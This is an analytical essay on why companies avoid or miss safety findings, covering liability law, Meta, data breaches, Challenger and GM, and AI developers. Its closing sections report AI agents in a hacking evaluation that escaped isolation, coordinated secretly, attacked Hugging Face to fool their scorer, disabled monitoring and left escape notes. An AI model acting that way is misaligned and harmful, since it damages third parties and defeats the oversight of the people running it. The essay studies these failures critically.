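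Developers have a legitimate reason for some of this reticence. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that publishing a test lets outsiders check and improve it, but that a test about weapons may itself contain dangerous information. That risk justifies withholding questions about growing a virus, but it is hardly a reason to withhold how many attempts the model had at answering them.

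In the policies that METR reviewed, developers accept the critics' standard by committing to evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. But outsiders can't check whether developers keep that commitment while their reports leave out how they tried to elicit those capabilities.

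## How the law treats what a company knew

In the Larkfield example, the company pays for 60% of the harm if it knew about a hazard and 10% if it never tested. No court applies percentages like these, but several legal rules do make a company pay more if it knew about a hazard, and others make it pay more if it failed to find out. American rules matter most because most of the leading developers and the lawsuits against them are in the United States.

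### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge means someone was aware of the fact. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learned through their work. So when Larkfield's biologist read the score of 66, Larkfield probably knew it in the legal sense, even though the head of product did not.

Constructive knowledge covers what a careful company would have found out. A federal appeals court gave the classic American statement of this principle in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products as thoroughly as the dangers warranted. An asbestos company could not escape liability by arguing that it had never studied how the dust affected the workers who breathed it.

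In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, had copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where fryers were sold without US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he found no infringement. The Court decided that a jury could treat Pentalpha as if it had known about the patent.

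Pentalpha hired someone to look but withheld what he needed to find the answer, which is close to running an evaluation with deliberately weak elicitation. But the legal standard for wilful blindness is hard to meet. Larkfield could skip its test without being wilfully blind, because a 10% chance of a hazard is not a high probability. The rule would apply if early results pointed strongly to a dangerous ability and a manager cancelled the full test to avoid confirming it. If a company is only uncertain, victims have to rely on constructive knowledge.

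Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish and deter. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. The biologist's knowledge would not be enough to meet this requirement, so it matters a good deal whether anyone reported her score to someone at that level.

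Plaintiffs learn what a company knew through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. The documents can include test results, draft reports and chat messages. The main exception is legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If the biologist emails her score to Larkfield's lawyer, the email may be privileged, but the plaintiffs can still ask her what the score was.

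### Why liability may discourage research

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) makes the fullest argument that these rules discourage research. It concerns products such as industrial chemicals, whose harm may take decades to appear and then looks like an ordinary cancer. The victim must prove that the product more likely than not caused the illness, and every American court requires some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of harm. The manufacturer is usually best able to do this research, but it would also have to pay if the research showed harm.

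Some of the missing research isn't feasible. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, at the doses humans receive, researchers would need six million animals. But ordinary animal studies are feasible, and Wagner objects that courts make victims bear the consequences when nobody has done those either. Victims rarely have the time or money to do the studies themselves. The government does some, but by 1987 it had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated.

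A manufacturer that does no research is therefore practically immune from liability, while one that tests and finds a hazard gives plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise lack. Some states excuse a company whose testing was state of the art, meaning it used all the knowledge available at the time. Wagner doubts that this defence reassures anyone, because plaintiffs can usually choose to sue in other states. A jury may also decide that the testing fell slightly short, and then the company loses the defence and the plaintiffs can use its test results against it.

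Wagner found a similar pattern in regulation. A company that told the Environmental Protection Agency about a worrying result could expect a demand for more tests or a long proceeding about restrictions. The agency would probably leave alone a company that had nothing to report because it had never looked.

The economist and legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar describes a related problem with recalls in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005). A recall prevents future injuries, but people who are already hurt can also learn from it what hurt them and whom to sue. A manufacturer may therefore hesitate to act on a hazard for much the same reason it hesitates to look for one.

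### Objections to the argument

The argument makes four assumptions, each partly right: that legal opponents can obtain a company's findings, that proof that the company knew of a problem raises what it pays, that not knowing rarely costs it as much, and that managers act accordingly.

Opponents can obtain a company's findings, but the company can use them too. If Larkfield tested carefully and found nothing, it would want the jury to see the results. The law also gives a company some protection when it fixes a fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. But the rule does little to protect research, because many courts still let plaintiffs use the investigation that led to the repair.

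Proof that a company knew about a hazard hurts the company most when it did nothing in response. A jury has little reason to punish a company that found a hazard before launch and fixed it, so Wagner's argument is strongest where a fix is very expensive or impossible, for example when the same property makes a chemical both useful and toxic.

The duty to test is the main reason to doubt that a company risks little by staying ignorant. Wagner cites two California decisions that set a demanding standard. In one, the court expected the maker of a medical device to have done long-term animal studies. In the other, *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), it expected a tampon manufacturer to have done follow-up studies once customers complained of symptoms of toxic shock syndrome. The court in *West* also upheld punitive damages, which shows that a company can be punished for testing too little as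 well as for ignoring test results.

But even when a manufacturer had a duty to test, the victim must still prove that the product caused the illness. If nobody did the study, a court can find that the manufacturer should have investigated and still reject the claim for lack of evidence. Many American courts also refuse to treat failure to test as a wrong in itself. The plaintiff must show that a proper test would have revealed the danger, and that a warning or a better design would then have prevented the injury. Courts could address this problem by presuming causation whenever a manufacturer had skipped basic tests. Some companies would then pay for illnesses their products did not cause, but they could avoid that by testing.

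Wagner limits the argument to delayed harms because victims can prove immediate ones more easily. Causation is also easier to prove when a disease is very rare and doctors can trace it to a single substance. The same distinction matters for AI. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, that company may be able to prove what happened within days from its own records, without the developer's research. But if a chatbot slightly worsens depression among millions of users, no single user can show this without a large study, and the developer holds most of the data. Fear of liability should therefore discourage research on harms like the worsened depression much more than research on harms like the break-in.

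The claim that managers act on these incentives has the least direct support. Wagner infers it from how little companies test. More than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. The US National Research Council found enough information for at least a partial health assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

These figures show that companies test when regulators require it, but not that they would test more if they had less to fear from lawsuits. A cheap chemical may not earn enough to pay for years of animal studies, even if nobody could sue over the results. The figures also date from the 1980s, and in 2016 Congress made it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency to order tests. Better evidence would come from people inside companies who saw how lawyers and managers decided what to study.

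### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had limited research on children who used its virtual-reality products. They and other current and former employees had given Congress many internal documents. According to the *Washington Post*, the documents indicated that lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked Meta's research on teenagers in 2021. Lawyers also suggested that researchers run sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege or describe their findings in vaguer terms.

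Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said a manager then ordered the recording deleted. If that is true, the deletion could be suppression, whereas vetoing a study for fear of the results would be deliberate ignorance.

Meta denied the accusations. It said that its critics had combined a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That plausibly explains deleting a recording, but not why lawyers would advise vaguer language. The number of approved studies is also weak evidence against the accusations, because Meta could have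 approved that many and still vetoed the most worrying ones.

In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect some of the advice Meta's lawyers gave about research on teenagers. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta said the advice was routine and that nobody had deleted research findings. The ruling decides only whether the other side may see the documents, and does not establish that Meta committed fraud.

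In November 2025, Reuters reported on a newly unsealed court filing by American school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study, called Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that negative media coverage had influenced the participants, although some of its researchers believed the results and one employee compared staying silent to tobacco companies' behaviour over cigarettes.

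Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But the flaw would have been in the design from the start, and a company that objects only after seeing the results invites suspicion.

Meta also took part in a larger experiment with outside academics around the 2020 US election that paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. The academics published the results in 2025 and found that leaving either platform slightly improved users' emotional state. Whatever happened to Project Mercury, a company determined to avoid this question would not have helped outsiders answer it.

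In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375m in civil penalties. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had harmed her mental health. It awarded her $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages. Meta disputed both verdicts.

In both trials, the plaintiffs relied on Meta's internal documents, including its own research. The Los Angeles jurors saw Project MYST, a Meta survey of teenagers and parents that found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their use. The punitive damages doubled the award in that case, so what the companies knew apparently cost them as much as the harm itself. But the jurors also heard about product design and executives' emails, so nobody can work out how much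 smaller the award would have been without the research.

The Meta dispute is fairly good evidence that lawyers intervene in research when findings may become public. It is weaker evidence that they do so out of concern about liability, because the restrictions reportedly followed a leak, and bad publicity from a leak can hurt a company even if nobody sues.

### Written reports after data breaches

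In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a clearer effect of liability. They interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers, and studied court documents.

When hackers break into a company, it usually hires investigators to find out how they got in. Customers whose data was stolen may sue and want the investigators' report. Companies therefore often have an outside lawyer hire the investigators, so they can argue that the report is privileged.

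Courts have not always accepted this. After the American bank Capital One suffered a breach in 2019, its law firm brought in the security company Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The court thought the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit, and noted that about 50 employees and four regulators had received it.

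Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers responded by restricting what investigators wrote and who could read it. Some told investigators to leave out recommendations for improving security, and some advised against any written report. Lawyers also limited direct contact between the investigators and the company's technical staff. These restrictions reduced what the people responsible for preventing future breaches could learn about what had happened.

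The company could still find out what had happened, but these lawyers kept the finding from becoming a document that opponents could obtain, which also kept it from colleagues. Larkfield could do the same by having its biologist report the score of 66 to a lawyer by telephone.

The study relies on people's accounts of their own work and does not measure whether companies with thinner reports suffered more breaches. But lawyers and investigators had little reason to invent a practice that makes them look bad. The study supports the claim that fear of discovery changes what companies record and share. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies investigate in the first place, since a company that has just been hacked can hardly avoid trying to find out how.

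### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, though lawyers who handle data breaches would probably have advised it to write much less. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

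The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about it. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a plaintiff expects to support with evidence later. No court has ruled on any of them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

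Much of the state's evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two company reports that appear in later parts of the complaint. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article, adds that the state relies on the Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains OpenAI's capability thresholds.

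| OpenAI's own statement | How California uses it |
|---|---|
| Nearly a decade of warnings about cyberattacks by AI | OpenAI understood the danger long before July |
| Assurances about secure test environments and strong monitoring, including in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI did not do what it had told the public it was doing |
| An admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The Hugging Face attack was one incident among many |
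| A report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Its models deceive the systems meant to supervise them |
| A research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise | The risk grows as development continues |

OpenAI reported these 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

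The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. In August, state attorneys general had similarly argued in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks" before July. They cited accounts of an agent that had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls, and of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

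A company that ignored the signs had actual knowledge of them, whereas one that missed them would be liable only if it should have noticed. California doesn't have to choose which to allege at this stage, and may never have to for some of its claims, because the state's Unfair Competition Law generally does not require proof that a business knew its conduct was wrong. However, courts consider how wilful the misconduct was when they set civil penalties under that law.

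California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Courts sometimes count each misleading communication instead, which could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works under a court order, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than penalties for 80 incidents.

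The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire dates the investigative subpoena to 30 September and quotes the state's claim that the company "failed to substantially comply". NPR also reports an accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

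OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong, had strengthened its safeguards and would continue to share information with the Attorney General. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more spending on monitoring.

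Other plaintiffs have used OpenAI's self-criticism in the same way. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who had a mental health crisis while using GPT-4o, quotes the company's admission that the model had been too supportive and disingenuous. It also quotes a warning from OpenAI's own safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and concludes that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous. These allegations are also untested. The company made its admission after releasing the model, so it does not prove what the company knew beforehand, although the researchers' warning might.

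A cautious lawyer could read these complaints and advise OpenAI to investigate and publish less. But the state's subpoena did not immediately have that effect. OpenAI's report that agents could disable monitoring and its research on supervision both came out after 30 September, when the company already knew it was under investigation. OpenAI may have held back worse findings, or calculated that openness would help it in court or with the public, or both. Still, its decision to publish shows that fear of creating evidence did not outweigh all its other concerns.

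Silence would not have kept OpenAI out of court either, because Hugging Face detected the attack independently and reported it to the FBI. California also treats the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as part of the wrongdoing, so knowing less would have made that part of the case worse for OpenAI. Wagner's distinction between immediate and delayed harms would predict this. An attack on another company has a victim who can prove it, while the harm in the Lines case is much harder to trace without the developer's own data.

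### Protecting findings from lawsuits

If fear of lawsuits does discourage research or honest reports, one remedy is to stop plaintiffs from using them. Some American courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which protects an organisation's candid review of its own mistakes. It goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' deaths and treatment. The court thought doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their words could be used in a malpractice trial.

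Most federal courts have been reluctant to extend the idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to let a shipping company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. The court said companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, above all to avoid the accidents that lead to lawsuits. And because protection depends on which judge hears the case, a manager deciding whether to commission a study can't count on it.

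Congress gave health care firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports and analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which collect them from many hospitals and look for patterns. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court. The Act does not cover the patient's medical record, or other records that the hospital keeps separately, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment she received. Aviation has a comparable system for pilots to report their own mistakes in confidence.

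Hospitals seem to value the protection. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation, and that most of those hospitals thought the feedback had helped prevent harm. But this is the hospitals' own opinion, and it doesn't show how many patients avoided injury or how many reports staff would have written anyway.

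The objection to all such shields is that they may hide evidence injured people need. The Los Angeles plaintiff would have had a weaker case without Meta's internal research. Hospitals have also tried to stretch the 2005 Act by claiming that it protected incident reports state law required them to keep. The health department responded in 2016 with guidance that hospitals could not use the Act to avoid their other record-keeping duties. A broad privilege for AI developers would encourage the same tactic, since a company could label almost any embarrassing test a safety review.

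A shield may not lead to more testing, since Larkfield would launch with a known hazard if knowing about it cost nothing extra. Patient safety organisations avoid some of this problem because doctors and nurses rarely gain anything from repeating a mistake. But a developer that finds a flaw just before launch gains by leaving it in place if it is expensive to fix.

A sensible shield for AI developers would therefore be narrow. It could protect frank discussion of an incident, such as a reviewer's opinion of what colleagues should have done, but let plaintiffs obtain logs, test scores and the dates managers received them. It could also apply only to developers that gave a regulator the full findings and fixed the problem in time. Such a shield would address the breach lawyers' worry about written recommendations while still letting the people affected find out what happened.

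Lawmakers can instead leave the evidence available and reduce the punishment. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy does this by cutting penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, though it does not stop private victims from suing.

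## Ignorance that nobody chose

Changing the consequences a company faces for knowing about a hazard helps only if somebody in the company is weighing those consequences. In some of the best-studied industrial failures, investigators found people who had written down the fault, worried about it and tried to deal with it. Few of them seem to have preferred not to know, yet their organisations carried on as if nobody knew about the fault.

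### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, had known for years that gas was damaging the rings. The evening before the launch, they advised against flying because of the cold.

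After years of work on NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed their rules closely and had honestly believed the joint would hold. She had begun her research expecting to find something like the obvious explanation, that the managers gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

She explains that belief by the normalisation of deviance, in which a group repeatedly finds evidence that departs from its expectations, accepts it each time for a technical reason, and gradually comes to regard it as normal. According to the design, gas should never have damaged the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away part of one. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose a good deal more rubber and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind the first. They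 classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original expectation that there would be none.

By 1985, most flights were coming back with damaged rings. On one flight that April, gas burned through the first ring in a joint and began to burn the second. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, so only someone who compared the latest with the first would have noticed how much the standard had changed.

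Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information keeps people from understanding what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before each launch, four levels of NASA and its contractors reviewed the risks, and each level had less time and shorter summaries than the one below. Pages of tests and reservations reached the top as a statement that the risk was acceptable. Senior officials received far more paper than they could read, so they relied on the signatures of the people below them. Larkfield's weekly summary, with its line "testing complete", has the same effect on a smaller scale.

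Thirty-four people at three sites joined a call on the eve of the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers, who had only a few hours to prepare, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), because the worst leak had occurred at that temperature, on the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected that a launch at 75°F had also leaked. They expected numbers, but the engineers could not say how much worse the cold would make the leaks. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections.

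When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed. Nobody answered, so the people at the other two sites did not learn that engineers in Utah still objected. The senior officials with the final say did not know the call had taken place.

On the call, people compared only the launches that had damaged the rings, and among those there was no clear link with temperature. The files also covered the undamaged launches, which could have settled the argument, but nobody had compared the two groups, so there was no result to hide. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged launches, it counted damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

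Not everyone accepts Vaughan's account. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers on the call, had warned Thiokol's management in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives, and he blamed the managers who overruled him. Vaughan's evidence explains well why the managers had trusted the joint until that evening. It explains less well why the specialists, once they had changed their minds, had to prove that launching was dangerous, while the managers did not have to prove that it was safe.

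### Why staff keep quiet

The engineers who said nothing when the call resumed kept others from learning what they knew. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken use the title phrase for the widespread withholding of concerns about problems at work. They attribute this silence to employees coming to share the beliefs that speaking up achieves nothing and that it is dangerous.

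Managers can create these beliefs without meaning to. Many dislike criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also assume that employees who complain are acting out of self-interest, or that everyone agrees in a healthy organisation. Such managers set up few channels for bad news and react badly when they hear it. Employees tell one another what happened to the last person who complained, so even somebody who has never seen a colleague punished may keep quiet. The managers then hear no objections and assume that everyone agrees with them.

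Morrison and Milliken were proposing a theory, but in 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most commonly because they feared being seen as a troublemaker or something similar. But almost anyone can remember one such occasion in a career, so the figure is weak evidence of how often employees keep quiet about a danger.

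Counting complaints doesn't solve the problem either, because a low count may mean that an organisation is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002, a General Motors engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014. It then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than 11 years.

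Valukas traced much of the delay to how GM's engineers classified stalling. When drivers of the new Chevrolet Cobalt complained in 2004 and 2005 that it stalled on the road, the engineers treated the problem as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. A fix therefore had to justify its cost in a way that a safety fix did not. Committees considered several fixes and rejected them. GM instead told dealers to suggest that customers take heavy items off their key rings.

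The engineers had overlooked the airbags. GM had designed them to turn off with the ignition so that they would not deploy in a parked car, but the people handling the stalling complaints did not realize that the same fault could disable the airbags. Other staff investigated crashes in which airbags had failed but did not consider the ignition switch. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers were settling claims over some of these crashes. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper suggested in a report on a fatal crash that the position of the switch had disabled the airbags. GM had a copy of the report in its files, but its own investigators took years to reach the same conclusion.

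In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were confined to older cars, but the parts records showed no change to the switch, and DeGiorgio told them there had been none. In 2013, an expert working for the parents of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared an old switch with a new one and found the difference. GM took about ten more months to order a recall. Its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

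Employees told Valukas about the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out. In the "GM salute", a person crosses his arms and points at his colleagues, meaning that the problem belongs to someone else. Steven Oakley, who drafted the advice to dealers, avoided the word "stall" because it might suggest a safety problem. He also said he had been reluctant to press safety issues because he believed GM had pushed his predecessor out for doing so. Several employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

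### When a gap becomes a choice

The engineers who classed the stalling as an inconvenience were wrong about the danger, but their ignorance looks unintended, since there is no sign that they chose the label to avoid learning about the airbags. The missing notes, by contrast, were a choice, like the thin reports that lawyers prefer after data breaches. Both kept information from colleagues as well as from opponents in court.

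DeGiorgio's denial would be suppression if he remembered changing the switch, but he told Valukas that he did not remember. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM agreed to pay $900m and admitted that it had failed to tell its regulator about the fault. Some of its staff had connected the switch with the airbags by spring 2012, so the company was withholding a finding from then on. GM's chief executive had earlier said that Valukas found no conspiracy to cover up the facts, but GM had paid for his report and his law firm had worked for the company before.

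Ignorance can reasonably be called unchosen until somebody who could fix it notices it. Once a manager realises that two departments are separately investigating the same crashes, keeping them apart is a decision. It is deliberate ignorance if the manager keeps them apart because of what the departments might find together. Managers can usually reply that they have many gaps in knowledge to close and little time, and often that is true.

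Some gaps in a company's knowledge also persist because they are convenient, although nobody decides to keep them. A department that keeps bringing its superiors unwelcome findings may lose a few posts in each reorganisation, while a quieter one keeps its budget. After several years the company finds less than it used to, with no written record of why.

### Haste and divided teams at AI developers

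AI developers work much faster than NASA or GM did. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had fit GPT-4o's safety testing into a single week and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess new models, though one tester had been given six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

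Automation can shorten a test without weakening it. But testers also need time to learn how to draw out what a new model can do, so they tend to draw out less when they are rushed.

Safety teams also compete with product teams for computing power. The OpenAI team never received the 20% it was promised. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and criticised the company's priorities. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's leaders replied that they would accept later releases if a model took longer to meet their safety bar.

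Companies can put testers in a separate team or place them among the engineers, and each arrangement creates its own blind spots. Testers in a separate team have less reason to worry about the launch date, but they depend on the builders to tell them what has changed in the model. In summer 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, press reports said that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved responsibility for areas such as biology and cyberattacks to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for such a change: a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, whereas specialists placed among the engineers work next to the people who can fix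 the fault. But those specialists may then report to a manager who has a product to launch.

Frequent reorganisation makes either arrangement worse, because testers lose their contacts in other departments when those departments change. The Next Web lists three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026.

Interviews with people doing related work suggest that these problems are common. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said their work began only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and did not count towards their performance targets. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found that ethics staff at technology companies had trouble getting attention in organisations built around product launches, lost useful relationships when teams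 were reshuffled, and took personal risks when they raised concerns. Both studies rely on what people said about their own employers, and most of the interviewees worked on matters such as fairness, not on whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The studies show that the conditions described by Vaughan and by Morrison and Milliken exist in the industry, but not how often those conditions have caused a developer to miss something dangerous.

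### How OpenAI learned of its agents' attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, and many had tasks that nobody could solve by the intended method. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

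OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
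| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that somebody had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and added restrictions, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a security breach the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
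| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They asked Hugging Face to cancel them |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it first. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face's breach on 20 July, when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with that breach. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system during its investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

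OpenAI had security tools monitoring its networks and staff on call to respond to alerts, but it was not routinely checking the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. The models write out their reasoning as text before they act, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents described the attack as out of bounds and unethical but joined in anyway. OpenAI's monitoring of such text had concentrated on its own staff's use of models for coding. The company says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for.

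Nobody could have read all of this text unaided. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent's record often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse about 1,300 of these records, and still had to rely on AI-written analysis they considered error-prone. But an automatic monitor only has to flag a few alarming passages for a person to read, which is much easier than reconstructing a week of events.

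After the attack, OpenAI also found earlier signs in its training records. Agents had increasingly probed parts of their surroundings they were not meant to touch, especially when the tools they needed did not work. Some had received rewards for tasks they completed this way, which would have encouraged the habit. OpenAI had these records before July but apparently had not searched them for this pattern.

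Structural secrecy is the best-documented part of the failure. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June. OpenAI also acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. The responders in July dealt with a compromised service, and it might have taken a different kind of specialist to recognise that its agents were also organising themselves. GM's engineers made a similar mistake when they treated a stalling car as an inconvenience.

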